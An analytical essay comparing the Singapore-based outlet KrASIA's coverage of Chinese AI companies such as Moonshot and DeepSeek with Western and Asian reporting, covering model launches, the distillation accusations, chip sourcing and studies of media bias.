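Some of KrASIA's listing pages give a good deal of space to robots and gadgets. One archive page includes a two-minute News item on the DR02, a humanoid robot from Deep Robotics. The headline calls it "the world's first IP66-rated humanoid robot", meaning that it is rated as resistant to dust and strong jets of water. The summary says only that it is "said to be" the first and doesn't name the source, which was probably the manufacturer. The same page has a ten-minute Feature on Plaud, a maker of AI notetakers that sold well abroad before launching in China. The question is whether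 Chinese customers will pay for a device that competes on focus rather than price. Neither item shows a date, but the page seems to be from around autumn 2025.

The table below sorts the nine items on that page (A) and nine more on another KrASIA listing (B) by main subject, based on their headlines and summaries. Each item counts once.

| Main subject | Page A | Page B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
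| Funding, deals and stock-market listings | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Other company and industry news | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Robots and AI devices | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| AI software and its users | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Energy policy and infrastructure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI safety or AI governance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. An article on AI drug developers counts as deals because its headline is about deals, and one on ByteDance's revenue and rising AI costs counts as company news. The energy item is about connecting Southeast Asia's power grids, which involves the region's governments but not their AI policies.

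The closest thing to an article on AI safety is a News piece on Chinese chatbots for older people, "Auntie AI". Its headline and summary are mostly about companies attracting these users, followed by the phrase "experts warn on risks". The full article may cover those risks in much more detail.

The 18 items are a small sample, and not a random one, because neighboring articles on a listing come from around the same time. Even if a random sample of 18 included no articles on AI safety or governance, their true share could still be as high as about 15%. The count supports the conclusion that funding and products get much more space, but it can't show that KrASIA ignores safety.

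KrASIA's longer articles on R1, Kimi K2 and Moonshot's fundraising discuss cost, performance and competition, but not how the developers test their models for dangerous uses, or what happens when anyone can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards. These questions would have been natural to ask about DeepSeek in particular, because ChinaTalk had already pointed out in its introduction to the 2024 interview with Liang that DeepSeek's mission statement didn't mention safety.

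## How its coverage compares with Western reporting

KrASIA and its Western competitors have covered many of the same events. Three are useful for comparison: two model launches by Moonshot, and the dispute over whether Chinese companies trained their models on American ones. Several Asian outlets also covered these events, and their articles help separate KrASIA's own habits from those of business journalists in general.

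### Kimi K2 Thinking

On 6 November 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons step by step before it answers. KrASIA's Pulse covered the release four days later. It repeated the benchmark claim and Moonshot's statement that its API was up to ten times cheaper than those of American competitors. It quoted nobody and gave no sign of having checked either claim.

The *South China Morning Post* covered the same material more thoroughly, in an article that Malaysia's *The Star* reprinted as *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate*. It reported that K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions across many subjects, against 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. These scores came from Moonshot, so they weren't independent, but readers at least knew which test to look up. The *Post* calculated for itself that the API was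 six to ten times cheaper, which puts KrASIA's figure at the top of the range. It also noted that Moonshot hadn't commented on a CNBC report that training cost only US$4.6 million. Zhang Ruiwang, a system architect in Beijing, told the paper that Chinese models still lagged behind the best American ones and had to compete on cost. The *Post* has a conflict of interest of its own, because Alibaba, which bought the paper in 2016, backs Moonshot.

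*Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?* (Thorbecke, 2025), a Bloomberg column published a week after the Pulse, presented K2 Thinking as a challenge to Western dominance. It cited the research firm Artificial Analysis, whose overall index ranked the model second to OpenAI's newer GPT 5.1. That ranking is better evidence than results on benchmarks Moonshot chose, and it broadly supports what KrASIA had reported.

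A columnist with a week to write should do better than a two-sentence news item, so a fairer comparison is with the American trade site SiliconANGLE, which covered the launch the next day. Its article *Moonshot launches open-source 'Kimi K2 Thinking' AI with a trillion parameters* (2025) says the model can "reportedly" use outside tools 200 to 300 times in a row without human help. Relaying company claims as KrASIA does is therefore common in quick technology news.

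### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing). In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that the model's overall performance still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Bloomberg reported this correctly in a story that The Star published as *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026).

Fortune, by contrast, gave its readers a more flattering account of K3 than Moonshot gave its own customers. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, wrote that Moonshot claimed to have "substantially outperformed" GPT 5.6 Sol. Gordon was quoting from a press release, so Moonshot may have made a stronger claim to journalists than it made on its website. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a later technical article, placed K3 just behind the two American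 models on many benchmarks, which supports the more modest claim on the website.

The next day, Gordon (2026) covered the fall in technology shares in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. The chipmaker TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%, while Nvidia was down 1.2% by early afternoon in New York. Gordon pointed out that chip shares had been falling before the launch, so K3 can't explain the whole drop. The largest fall in the article, almost 30%, was at Z.ai, a Chinese developer that competes with Moonshot, so the selloff wasn't simply a matter of China gaining at America's expense. The Chinese business publication Caixin put more weight on the Chinese losses. Caixin Global's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) attributed a selloff in Chinese AI stocks to K3's popularity and pricing.

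Gordon quoted four outside specialists and cited one independent ranking, by Arena.AI, as putting K3 ahead of every other available model. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, a MarketWatch article by Ji and Pedone, was more precise, reporting that K3 led Arena's leaderboard for frontend code, which is the code for the parts of a website or app that users see. If Gordon meant the same leaderboard, Fortune presented a first place in one kind of programming as a first place overall.

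The most useful check was on cost. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that in Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 needed 21% fewer output tokens than Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, and scored 13 points higher. But Moonshot had raised its prices so much that K3 would probably still cost more per task. K3 cost USD 15 per million output tokens, compared with USD 50 for Fable 5 and USD 4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate how reliable K3 was in real work. Outside developers couldn't inspect the model until Moonshot released the weights, which it planned to do on 27 July.

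Searches for K3 by name turn up no KrASIA article on the launch, but they cover only part of the site, so they don't show that KrASIA ignored the model. KrASIA's late-July article on Moonshot's valuation is about fundraising and the planned stock-market listing, so it isn't a fair basis for judging KrASIA's launch coverage.

### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. The developer doesn't need access to the first model's parameters or training data.

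AI companies regularly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) calls the method legitimate. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission, and in the post it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

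Western outlets relied on Anthropic for this story much as KrASIA relies on Moonshot. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) at least attributed the claim to Anthropic in its headline, and it correctly described the offence as a breach of Anthropic's terms of service. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law", although the statement it quoted mentions only the terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune also asked where standard industry practice begins. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, asked how much distillation had improved the Chinese models, which nobody can work out from the number of exchanges.

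In July the US government accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to develop K3, and of using banned Nvidia chips. The OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, first attributes the claims to the government but then states as fact that the actions "constitute intellectual property theft".

Reuters gave more of the Chinese side in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one reason among several. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argued that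 a US government memo on the dispute was meant to keep AI access and competition aligned with American interests. The Chinese officials have a point about the technique. Gordon mentions that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines didn't need fake accounts. Neither Chinese argument deals with the use of such accounts.

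The same kind of search turns up no KrASIA article on the September accusation or on distillation in general, though, as with K3, one may exist.

### Access to companies

KrASIA's supporters could point to its access to Chinese founders and investors, mostly through 36Kr. In the adapted article on Kimi K2.5 from February 2026, for example, Deng draws on Moonshot's discussions with investors and an internal letter from its founder, Yang Zhilin. Deng reports that Moonshot's overseas revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue, and that the number of paying users worldwide had quadrupled after the launch. The article also explains Moonshot's strategy in more depth than Fortune's pieces on K3. Yang thought good training data was growing too slowly to keep up with computing power, so Moonshot was trying to get more out of its models by having up to 100 agents work on parts of a task at once.

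The same article shows the drawback of relying on that access. Deng gives no starting figures, and a company with very few paying users can easily quadruple them. The claim that groups of agents made large searches three to ten times more efficient comes from Moonshot's "internal measurements". The main outside evidence is K2.5's third place on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. Deng doesn't quote any customers, competitors or critics.

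Other outlets have good access too. Reuters reported in The Standard's *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push* that it had seen a fundraising document, which put Moonshot's valuation at US$30 billion in June 2026 and its total fundraising at more than US$5.5 billion. Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026) used corporate filings to establish that Yang owned about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity. Reporters don't need a founder's goodwill to use filings, and KrASIA could use them in more of its articles on private companies.

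Any outlet can hire people who read Chinese, but some Western outlets made little use of Chinese sources when DeepSeek became famous. In a February 2025 opinion piece for UTS ACRI, *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, the Australian media scholar Wanning Sun complained that Australian coverage was either "hysterical" about national security or "hyperbolic" about the damage to American companies. Sun used Liang Wenfeng's interviews with Waves to describe how he was trying to get Chinese companies to do original research instead of following others. Yet even Sun called Waves "an obscure Chinese blog" and dated both interviews to 2023, although the second was from July 2024.

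KrASIA isn't always deferential to the companies it covers. Its 2024 article *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* opens with critics who found China's AI startups too alike and doubted that they could make money. The DeepSeek V4 article also gives several paragraphs to users' complaints. Parsers VC's list of 36Kr-related headlines includes a March 2026 story about an emergency meeting at Alibaba after the technical head of its Qwen models left suddenly. The list doesn't name the outlet for each item, so the story may not be KrASIA's, but 36Kr and its affiliates can evidently report bad news about a large company.

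However, these are all commercial troubles. There is no comparable example of KrASIA investigating censorship in a Chinese model or its use by the military. Its Pulse on the Manus review mentioned national security, but only as an obstacle to a deal. The reason could be screening at 36Kr, the wish to keep clients, or a business outlet's ordinary preference for business news.

### Security and the contest with America

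Western outlets have reported much more on security than KrASIA, and the best of their reporting is more reliable because it doesn't depend on one government's word. For example, in its reporting on the chips behind K3, summarised in Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*, Bloomberg established that Alibaba had supplied Moonshot with Nvidia chips, but its sources disagreed about which ones. Michael Kratsios, a US official, said they were from Nvidia's Blackwell family, which American companies may not sell to China. People close to Moonshot said they were H200s, an older type that China can buy in limited numbers. Alibaba denied that and confirmed only that it had rented out some Nvidia capacity. Another source said Moonshot had a way to get Blackwell chips, but didn't specify whether it rented them, which is legal, or bought them.

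Asia Tech Review also mentions a Reuters investigation of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defence. Security reporting can also favour Chinese developers. Semafor covered research by CTGT, which tested 152 pairs of prompts on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown and found that censorship in Chinese models didn't necessarily carry over to models distilled from them. This finding weakens one argument for banning Chinese models in the US.

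Fortune's two articles on the K3 launch are less probing. They discuss American export controls at length but don't cover what safeguards K3 had or how it answered politically sensitive questions. Gordon also calls K3 "Mythos-level", after the Anthropic model that underlies Fable 5 and is reportedly the best in the world at cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot had compared K3 with Fable, and Gordon cites no cybersecurity test.

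Western outlets have been accused of treating Chinese AI as a contest with the United States, and examples are easy to find. MarketWatch described K3 as "haunting Silicon Valley", and Axios quoted someone who thought American AI labs were "clearly worried". Yet many Americans were customers. About ten days after the launch, Fortune (2026) described how people and companies in the US were adopting Chinese models, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which wanted to cut costs. KrASIA also frames Chinese AI as a contest with the US. Its headline for K2 Thinking was "Outperforms US rivals". Another KrASIA headline asked whether K2 would be China's next "DeepSeek moment", months before Bloomberg's column used the phrase.

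### What comparative studies have measured

A handful of articles can't show how often any outlet does these things. To measure that, researchers would have to classify a large sample of each outlet's articles by the same rules. No such study comparing Chinese and Western coverage of DeepSeek has turned up, though one may exist. Sun's piece is an opinion article and contains no counts.

Two older studies compare news from different countries, but neither is about AI or KrASIA. *No Permanent Friends or Enemies* (2019) compared how about 10,000 articles from Singaporean media and 5,700 from American media described relations between the US and China. The Singaporean outlets more often used words such as "strengthen" and "purchase", while the American outlets more often used "denounce" and "criticize". These findings may not apply to KrASIA, which is based in Singapore but takes much of its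 material from Beijing. The words also come from a list of the five largest differences, so they exaggerate how much typical articles differed.

*Spotting Information biases in Chinese and Western Media* (2017) is more relevant to what Chinese outlets leave out. The researchers used machine translation to match Chinese articles with Western ones on the same events, then read 200 Western articles about China for which the software had found no match. Of these, 71 were about politicians and the Communist Party, 64 about the environment, 31 about foreign affairs, and 22 about dissidents and artists. The other 12 had a Chinese match that the software had missed. The researchers suspected that Chinese state-controlled media avoided the unmatched subjects because they were sensitive, but they didn't test this. An outlet can also skip a story because its readers aren't interested. Technology companies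 weren't among the categories, so the study doesn't estimate how much Chinese outlets leave out when they write about AI.
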